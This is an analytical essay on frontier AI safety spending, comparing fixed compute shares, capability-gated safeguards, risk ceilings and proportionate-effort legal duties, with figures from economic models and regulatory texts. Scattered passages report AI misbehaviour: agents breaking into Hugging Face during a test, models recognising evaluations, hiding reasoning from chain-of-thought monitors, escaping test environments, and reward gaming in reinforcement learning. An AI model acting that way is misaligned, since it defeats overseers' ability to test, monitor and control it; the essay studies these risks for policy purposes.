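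Capability increases the damage in this model because firms give more capable AI more data, more connections to other systems and more freedom to act. Choi presents this as an assumption about firms whose access controls have fallen behind, not as a law about AI. If a firm restricts each system to what its task requires, better AI need not increase the damage or require more defence. The square root also depends on the breach formula he chose. With a different formula, the general point is more likely to hold than the numbers are.

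A firm can also respond to danger by using less AI. Suppose the loss size is 4 and the firm scores 4 on Choi's measure of how ready its organisation is to benefit from AI. If capability rises from 1 to 4, the best level of deployment falls from 2 units to 1, and total defence rises from 2 units to 3. Someone looking only at the security budget would see the 50% increase but miss that the firm had also halved its use of AI. The closest parallel for a frontier developer is limiting who may use a new model, which may lower risk a great deal while adding little to safety spending.

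### Why a company stops too early

A company that applies the rule to its own finances will spend less on safety than society would want, because it counts only the harm it would bear itself. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer in the first table 15% of the damage, its first $50 million of safety work would save it $75 million. The next $50 million would save it only $37.5 million, so it would stop at $50 million, a quarter of the right amount for society. If it bore only 5% of the damage, it would spend nothing.

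Competition can make this worse. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if somebody does. Each one tries to maximise

chance of no disaster × chance of winning − chance of disaster × own loss − cost of compute

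Two identical developers each have a 50% chance of winning the race. When one of them makes a disaster less likely, half of the gain goes to its rival, and the developer ignores that half when it sets its safety budget. It also ignores harm to anyone outside the race. Spending on performance is worth more to each developer than to the two together, because it raises one's chance of winning by lowering the other's. This analysis leaves out the benefit that customers get from better AI systems.

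The same model shows how keeping safety's share of compute constant can fail. In one version, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute devoted to them, but better performance also makes safety harder to achieve. Suppose each 1% gain in performance reduces safety by about 2%. If a developer quadruples both kinds of compute, performance doubles. On its own, the extra safety compute would double safety, but the better performance divides it by four, so the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by half. To keep the odds the same, the developer would have to increase safety compute sixteenfold. If each 1% gain in performance reduced safety by less than 1%, quadrupling both kinds of compute would make the system safer.

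This also determines whether more expensive compute would help. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Jensen and colleagues find that higher compute prices by themselves increase safety among identical developers only if scaling up safety and performance together makes disaster more likely. Otherwise, developers cut safety by enough to outweigh the benefit of weaker models. The tax could still pay for enough research to make up for this.

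Subsidising one developer's compute may also raise the probability of disaster at first. A very large subsidy avoids this, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues also find that helping a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often makes everyone less safe. These results come from a computer model of a simplified race, not from observations of real companies, but they give reason to doubt that supporting the most careful developer necessarily reduces risk.

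A developer may therefore be right that competition prevents it from spending more. That explains why its budget is too low but doesn't make it sufficient. Competitive pressure is also a reason to apply this standard to every developer at once, as with a minimum share.

### Who should give up the compute?

If a regulator requires more safety work, the developer has to take chips from another use. Gan compares taking them from customers with taking them from capability research. In his model, the developer starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything. The catastrophe in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI.

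Taking compute for safety research from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each capability arrives, but it also exposes people to each level of danger for longer and makes customers wait longer for the finished AI and for any chips that capability research no longer needs. In Gan's main case, it is better to take compute only from customers if they would receive more than 63.5% of it once the AI is finished. Below that share, some should come from capability research as well.

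The answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. When that share is very large, taking a little away causes only a short delay. Gan notes that at one frontier developer in 2026, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. From those accounts, he calculates that taking compute from capability research costs less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip freed from research.

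Gan looks for the lowest risk of catastrophe a regulator can achieve by taking at most 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service. He doesn't put a price on catastrophe itself. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, diverting resources from customer services to extra safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule he tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

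The reductions of 24 and 11 points are essentially the same result, because the policy roughly halves the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period) in both cases. It falls from about 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Like the starting probability, the halving depends on a judgement, here the assumption in Gan's model about how fast safety research makes AI less dangerous.

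His figures can still show how bad a catastrophe would have to be to justify the policy. Customers give up 2.1 months of services. If this reduces the risk by 24 percentage points, it is worthwhile as long as a catastrophe is worse than losing about 9 months of services. If it reduces the risk by 11 points, the threshold is about 19 months. Permanently losing control of AI would surely be worse than either, so the policy is worthwhile whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%. If a catastrophe were as bad as losing 50 years of services, the policy would be worthwhile at any starting risk above about 0.7%, provided that it still halved the hazard. The decision to do more safety research therefore depends much less on the probability of catastrophe than on whether the research works.

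### Using the rule without the numbers

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner list public guesses from below 0.01% to above 95%, including 0.38% from a group of experienced forecasters. If safety work removes a given fraction of the risk, a tenfold error in the probability causes a tenfold error in the estimated value of each dollar spent on it. Under Jones's other main assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety if the risk is 1% and nothing if it is 0.1%.

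His simulations do not remove this problem. In 65% of them, the best choice is to spend at least 1% of GDP, but that share depends on the ranges he chose and is not the probability that the country should spend that much. The simulations do show that a large budget can be justified without extreme assumptions. Someone who thinks the right amount is zero has to believe that the risk is very small, that money does little to reduce it, or some combination of the two.

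The productivity of safety research is at least as uncertain. Jones considers values from 0% to 99% for the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, which covers almost every possibility. Evidence about the returns to past safety work might narrow this range, but it mostly concerns weaker models. The first billion dollars may also reduce risk much more than the next hundred billion. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since then, but a sudden large increase in funding would probably raise salaries long before it produced many more good researchers. And if some of the research also makes models more capable, part of the spending could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

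A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, objects that the money could do more good elsewhere. Some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the $10 million per life that Jones uses. This is a serious argument for a donor choosing between causes, but it is much less persuasive as a defence of a developer, because the company creates the risk and would realistically spend the money on more capable models instead.

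Deriving one company's budget from a national figure is harder still. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 30 times Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total spending in 2025. No frontier developer could pay that, and Jones doesn't suggest that one should. His total could include government research, defences against engineered viruses and anything else that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Nor does it follow from his total that the spending should be divided equally. Society would get more safety for its money if those who could reduce risk most cheaply did most of the work, whereas a fixed minimum share requires the same percentage from everyone.

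In principle, a developer can apply the rule to its own projects rather than to the national total. Suppose a $10 million project might help to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The developer should fund it if it lowers the probability by one in 50,000, which prevents $20 million of expected harm, but not if it lowers the probability by one in 200,000, which prevents only $5 million. No test can distinguish these two cases. The developer would also have to estimate how much rivals would learn from the results, and whether a rival would soon cause the same catastrophe anyway. The company's own staff would mostly be guessing, and an outside judge would have even less information.

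## The case for tying capability to proven safeguards

Some people think a developer should train or release a more capable model only after showing that its safeguards are good enough for what that model can do. They think spending is the wrong thing to judge, because nobody can work out how much safety the last dollar adds, and a fixed percentage doesn't account for how dangerous the models are. Under their rule, a company could go ahead if it met the standard using 2% of its compute, but would have to wait if it fell short, even after using 40%.

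This is an outcome standard, and it adjusts for risk because more dangerous abilities call for stronger protection. Its success depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough and what evidence they use.

### How company safety frameworks work

Most frontier developers say they already follow a version of this rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published safety framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A California law, SB 53, also requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

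A typical framework has four steps. The company first describes a dangerous ability and sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability would require stronger protection. Its staff then test new models for the ability, ideally hard enough to avoid underestimating it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put a matching safeguard in place, such as a misuse filter or better security against theft. Finally, managers decide whether to go ahead, wait for the safeguard or stop.

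OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering for a biological agent without human help. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to have safeguards for a High model before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, because someone could steal it, or OpenAI could lose control of it, before release.

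Companies differ most on whether they commit to halting. All twelve frameworks include measures against misuse, but METR found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development, so they would not commit those companies to stop training after a failed test.

The thresholds rarely contain numbers. OpenAI's depends on what counts as "meaningful" help, and its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science of risk assessment is still young. That is a fair point, because a model's score on a biology exam is weak evidence of whether a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help. But a company with a qualitative threshold can decide what the words mean after it has seen the results.

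Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up at the company, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Many people would hesitate to call a 1.3-fold speed-up dramatic, but few would hesitate at threefold. With a numerical threshold, only the measurement would have been open to dispute. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to this by asking for measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached.

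### What Anthropic changed about pausing

In December 2025, Anthropic was one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but it rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

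In place of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety plans and a report on its overall risk every three to six months. Senior executives and the board can veto big advances in capability. The company also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also points out a problem with having two lists. If the industry-wide list describes what it would take to keep people safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

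Anthropic's best defence is that stopping alone may not make anyone safer. If its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards, the world faces nearly the same danger and Anthropic loses influence over the industry. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what others already pose. It may well be correct, but every developer in a close race can make it, and together they could then pass any threshold without any of them feeling responsible.

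A company can also hold a model back without having pledged to. Amodei says that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. That is real evidence of restraint, but it doesn't show what Anthropic will do when its lead is smaller. The old commitment at least gave outsiders a rule to compare with the company's conduct. The same weakness exists elsewhere, since all twelve companies on METR's list allow for revisions to their frameworks.

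### How much better must safeguards become?

If inherent risk rises from 100 units of expected harm in one model to 800 in the next, safeguards that stop 90% of the harm leave a residual risk of 10 units in the first model and 80 in the second. To keep residual risk at 10 units, the second model's safeguards must stop 790 of the 800 units, or 98.75%.

The share of harm that gets through has to fall from 10% to 1.25%, an eightfold reduction, even though the share blocked rises by less than nine percentage points. In general, if inherent risk grows by some factor, the share that gets through must shrink by the same factor.

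The evidence needed to prove this also grows. Suppose every harmful request is equally dangerous, and testers try randomly chosen ones against a filter. The last column shows how many they must try, without the filter failing once, to be 95% confident that it is good enough.

| Inherent risk | Share of harm to stop | Residual risk | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 29 |
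| 800 | 98.75% | 10 | 239 |
| 6,400 | 99.84% | 10 | 1,916 |

Running a few thousand tests on a filter is easy, so the number of tests alone does not make the standard impractical. But real attackers search for whatever works and then repeat it, rather than sending random requests, so a filter that passes 1,916 tests may fail against the first person who finds a new trick. Evidence about the model's own behaviour is weaker still, because models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

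The example also shows why supporters of this standard care so little about budgets. A developer could reach 98.75% by adding a second filter that catches seven eighths of what gets past the first. This might cost very little if the two filters have different weaknesses, but if the same trick defeats both, the second adds almost nothing, however much the developer spent on it.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

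In September 2026 Amodei wrote that safety work was falling further behind capabilities. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and international agreements. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would take some of the decisions away from companies.

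Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block training or use, including internal use, if a model passed certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Covering internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

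Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait.

Amodei still opposes a general pause. He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In his response to the essay, thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes safe development is possible, or how he would discover that he was wrong. This is a serious gap in a standard that rests on proof. A developer that promises to stop if it loses confidence should say in advance what evidence would make it stop.

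Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment first. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security research immediately.

Outsiders can hardly check either step, as techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and the company itself decides what counts as capability research or safety research. Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The critic accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's records might be able to confirm the rest.

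### Would the delays be long enough?

Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but estimates that they would gain little time. His estimates are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, throughout the period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

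He estimates that the six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can begin training in January with better methods than it had in November.

Lifland's larger objection is that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Short of that, he would rather limit research compute than rely on disputed judgement calls about individual models.

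The best reply is that officials don't need a precise estimate of risk if the developer has to prove that its model is safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, officials block the model and the company waits. A compute limit can't replace this review, because a developer that stays within the limit may still produce a model too dangerous for anyone to run. Lifland sees many huge problems with giving the government power to block models, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves. The two policies also complement each other, since a compute limit gives researchers time to develop safeguards and a review of each model checks whether they used that time well.

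But the reply creates a difficulty for Amodei, because a strict burden of proof amounts to the pause he opposes if no developer can yet prove that a much more capable model is safe. Officials could relax the burden to let development continue, but they would again have to make the disputed judgement calls that worry Lifland. Amodei's position works only if proof is hard enough to slow developers down but still within their reach, and he and Lifland disagree about whether it is.

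### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different kind of threshold in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

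loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text that the model did not see in training. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

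OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

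That uncertainty is Pachocki's main reason for using loss. Evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of, and the tests written for one generation of models soon become inadequate for the next. Loss has kept falling as general ability has risen, whether people or machines did the research. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many pretraining improvements in quick succession as early as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would speed up enough to keep pace.

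His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* noted that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. The milestone would need to be defined as exactly as the limit, or a company approaching the limit could declare that its monitoring was good enough.

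### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training when developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

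| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

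Kaplan also expects developers to game the number once a limit depends on it. If a limit restrains only pretraining, they may rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to score well instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, so part of the improvement may not be real.

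Pachocki himself had admitted several weaknesses in the measure, including its omission of reasoning. Companies use different test texts, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss can fall only as far as the unpredictability of the text allows, and nobody knows where that limit is. As models approach it, a small fall in loss may mean a large gain in ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

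Yudkowsky's point seems the most damaging to a risk-adjusted standard. If nobody can say what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do, nobody can know what safeguards it needs. A limit at 0.70 could still be very useful as a point to stop and assess the risks, but it would not show that the safeguards matched the danger.

Kaplan would combine several measures: capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, external auditors inside the company, and a wait before developers use a new model to build its successor. This combination is harder to game than any single number, but also harder to turn into a rule, because someone must decide what to do when the measures disagree. Pachocki's proposal is closer to this than it first appears, since he wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements".

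Both companies also face a problem with monitoring. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. He still thinks sufficiently capable monitors can catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment. If he is wrong, monitoring would become less effective as models became more capable.

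### A ceiling on risk

The most direct version of this standard limits residual risk itself. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests that each frontier company might be allowed to cause at most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

A ceiling of 1% a month allows an annual catastrophe risk of 11.4%, because the chance of getting through 12 months without a catastrophe is 0.99^12, or 88.6%. The ceiling applies to each company, so if five companies all operated at the limit and their risks were independent, the annual chance of a catastrophe would be about 45%. Whether anyone should tolerate these risks is a separate question from whether a ceiling could work.

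Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a monthly risk ceiling close to 1% and a limited delay. The scenario is again 18 months of full-speed development, and no stage may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival catch up. A powerful model adds risk every month it exists, and each step to a stronger model adds more, so a delay helps only if researchers use it to make the models safer.

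Without better protection, the final model's monthly hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. In the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months. The developer has at most 30 months, including the delay, so no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

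Gan's solution is to do safety research first and then follow the path that development would have taken at full speed. Because compute keeps growing, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute to follow that path, instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is about 70% as productive as Gan assumes. With research that productive, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed under the original assumption. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest policy of this kind needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1%.

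The 8% is not a forecast, because the assumed productivity of safety research is as much a judgement as the 75%. The model is more useful for comparing kinds of rules. If the rule fixes a share of compute, the regulator knows roughly when each capability will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. A ceiling on risk keeps the danger fixed, but the delay depends on how well safety research goes. Someone who fears catastrophe more than a foreign lead should prefer the ceiling, provided that assessors can measure the risk. Enforcing a fixed share requires knowing how a company uses its chips, whereas enforcing a ceiling would require telling a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 2% for an event that has never happened.

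## The case for a duty of proportionate effort

Judges and safety inspectors often have to decide whether a company did enough about a danger that nobody could measure precisely. They usually require the company to take precautions in proportion to the danger and to be able to justify not doing more. This rule doesn't set a safety budget or a ceiling on risk.

A large safety budget is no defence if the company left out a cheap filter that would have blocked an attack. Under this duty, a more dangerous model also justifies more expensive precautions.

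### The EU's rule on resources

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Under Measure 8.2 of its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), management must make sure that the people responsible for systemic risks get resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". These must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

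Measure 8.2 sets no percentage or minimum budget. The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so the required effort should rise with the risk. The requirements for testing are more specific. An appendix, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers also need enough compute to repeat their tests, and engineers to fix bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. A developer that gave its testers three days would therefore find that hard to justify. But a developer could argue that giving its alignment researchers 1% of its compute was appropriate, and Measure 8.2 alone would not be enough to decide whether it was.

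It is also unclear whose resources count. The chapter suggests making executives such as the head of research responsible for managing systemic risks, and having a separate executive with no role in research or products monitor them. A developer could therefore try to count much of the head of research's ordinary budget toward risk management. The chapter's instruction to interpret every measure by its purpose should rule this out, but an inspector would need a breakdown of the budget to notice.

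The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers guidance on this part of the code. It concentrates on who is responsible for what, which it finds most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for that measure. It covers resources in less depth. But anyone judging safety investment seems to need more guidance on resources than on responsibilities, because an outsider can easily find out whether a company has a chief risk officer but has far more trouble deciding whether that officer has enough staff and compute.

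By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). It is the only one of the five developers with the most computing power that hasn't signed the safety and security chapter. The chapter affects few of the smaller signatories, since its drafters assumed that only about 5–15 companies would have models advanced enough for its duties to apply.

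### How the EU can enforce it

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine providers, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

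Because the code is voluntary, the Office cannot fine anyone simply for breaking Measure 8.2. It would have to show a breach of the AI Act itself, for instance that a developer with too few safety staff had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Signing the code does not prove compliance with the Act, and Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties under the Act as the companies that did.

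The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler dates them to the 24th in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mondaq describes questions about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It could ask about resources in the same way. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and show them to the Office on request, so an official could ask why a developer turned down a particular safeguard or a request for more compute.

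### What American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports, or face civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that the framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The law sets no minimum for safety staff, money or compute.

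The law could still make a promise about resources enforceable, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer would risk a penalty if it fell short of a staffing level written into its framework, but would have little to fear if it had promised only "adequate" staffing.

Both California and New York considered going further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's governor then negotiated a law much closer to the one California had enacted, built around published plans and incident reports.

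### The negligence formula

American negligence law offers a way to decide which precautions are reasonable. In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and then sank. Ruling on the case three years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner should have taken the precaution if

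B < P × L

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is $100 million, so a developer should take a $50 million precaution that would remove the danger, and is negligent if it does not.

Few precautions remove a danger completely, so the comparison should use the loss the precaution would prevent. If the precaution removed 60% of the risk, it would prevent $60 million of expected harm and the developer should still pay for it. If it removed 40%, the developer could reasonably refuse. When a court applies the test to one precaution after another, it arrives at roughly the economists' rule about the last dollar of safety spending.

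Juries usually hear a vaguer instruction about what a reasonable person would have done, so few of them calculate anything. The formula is still useful because it directs attention to a specific precaution the defendant could have taken. It is hard to prove that OpenAI should have spent more on safety, but engineers can examine the claim that it should have cut these agents off from the internet during the test.

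### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British safety law, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Court of Appeal set this test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a rock fall killed a miner in a tunnel without supports. Safety engineers call the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a prosecuted employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

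Gross disproportion can be written as the factor by which a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before the developer may refuse it. With a factor of 3, a $100 million expected loss justifies spending up to $300 million to remove it. With a factor of 10, the developer might have to spend up to $1 billion. No single factor applies everywhere. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites evidence from the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers and, depending on the level of risk, between 2 and 10 for the public.

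The table applies both tests to four invented precautions, taken in order, against the same $100 million expected loss.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Must the developer take it under the negligence formula? | With a factor of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | $10 million | $50 million | Yes | Yes |
| Better protection against theft | $20 million | $25 million | Yes | Yes |
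| Large external testing programme | $30 million | $15 million | No | Yes |
| Second, independent filter | $20 million | $5 million | No | No |

Under the negligence formula, the developer spends $30 million and leaves $25 million of expected harm. With a factor of 3, it spends $60 million and leaves $10 million. An economist might object that the extra $30 million prevents only $15 million of expected harm. The usual defence is that the company gets the profit while other people bear the danger. The factor also leaves room for error. If the developer estimated the risk at a third of its true size, a factor of 3 would still make it take every precaution that the negligence formula would have required with the correct estimate.

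### Why supporters prefer a flexible duty

A proportionate duty can treat developers differently without a legislator having to write a rule for each one. A company with a dangerous model may devote ten times as large a share of its resources to safety as a company with a weak model, and both may be meeting the duty.

What the duty requires also changes with new knowledge. If researchers invent a $5 million filter that prevents $50 million of expected harm, every developer with a similar model should soon adopt it. Precautions that once seemed excessive may also become necessary when new evidence shows that a familiar danger is worse than people thought. A 25% minimum share for safety would stay the same in both cases.

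In Britain, a company cannot excuse itself from taking precautions by saying it can't afford them. A start-up with a very dangerous model must take the same precautions as a rich company or stop the dangerous work. The EU code is somewhat more lenient because it lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways where this is proportionate.

### Who estimates the risk?

Judging whether effort is proportionate requires some idea of the risk. If the chance of the $100 billion loss is 0.01% rather than 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $10 million. The $50 million precaution is then no longer required under the negligence formula, even if the expected loss is multiplied by 3.

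However, a judge doesn't need the exact probability. The negligence formula requires a $50 million precaution against a $100 billion loss if the precaution lowers the probability of that loss by more than one in 2,000. With a factor of 3, a reduction of one in 6,000 is enough. Specialists who disagree about whether the risk is 0.2% or 5% can therefore agree that the developer should pay for the precaution. The method fails when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they do for human extinction.

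Developers have the best information about the risk of their models, but also the strongest reason to choose a low estimate of it. Under the EU code, signatories define their own criteria for acceptable risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their methods and baselines differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare the results. A developer could underestimate the danger and then truthfully report that its safety effort was proportionate to its estimate. Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps, but officials would still need a baseline and a tolerable level of risk that the developer had not chosen.

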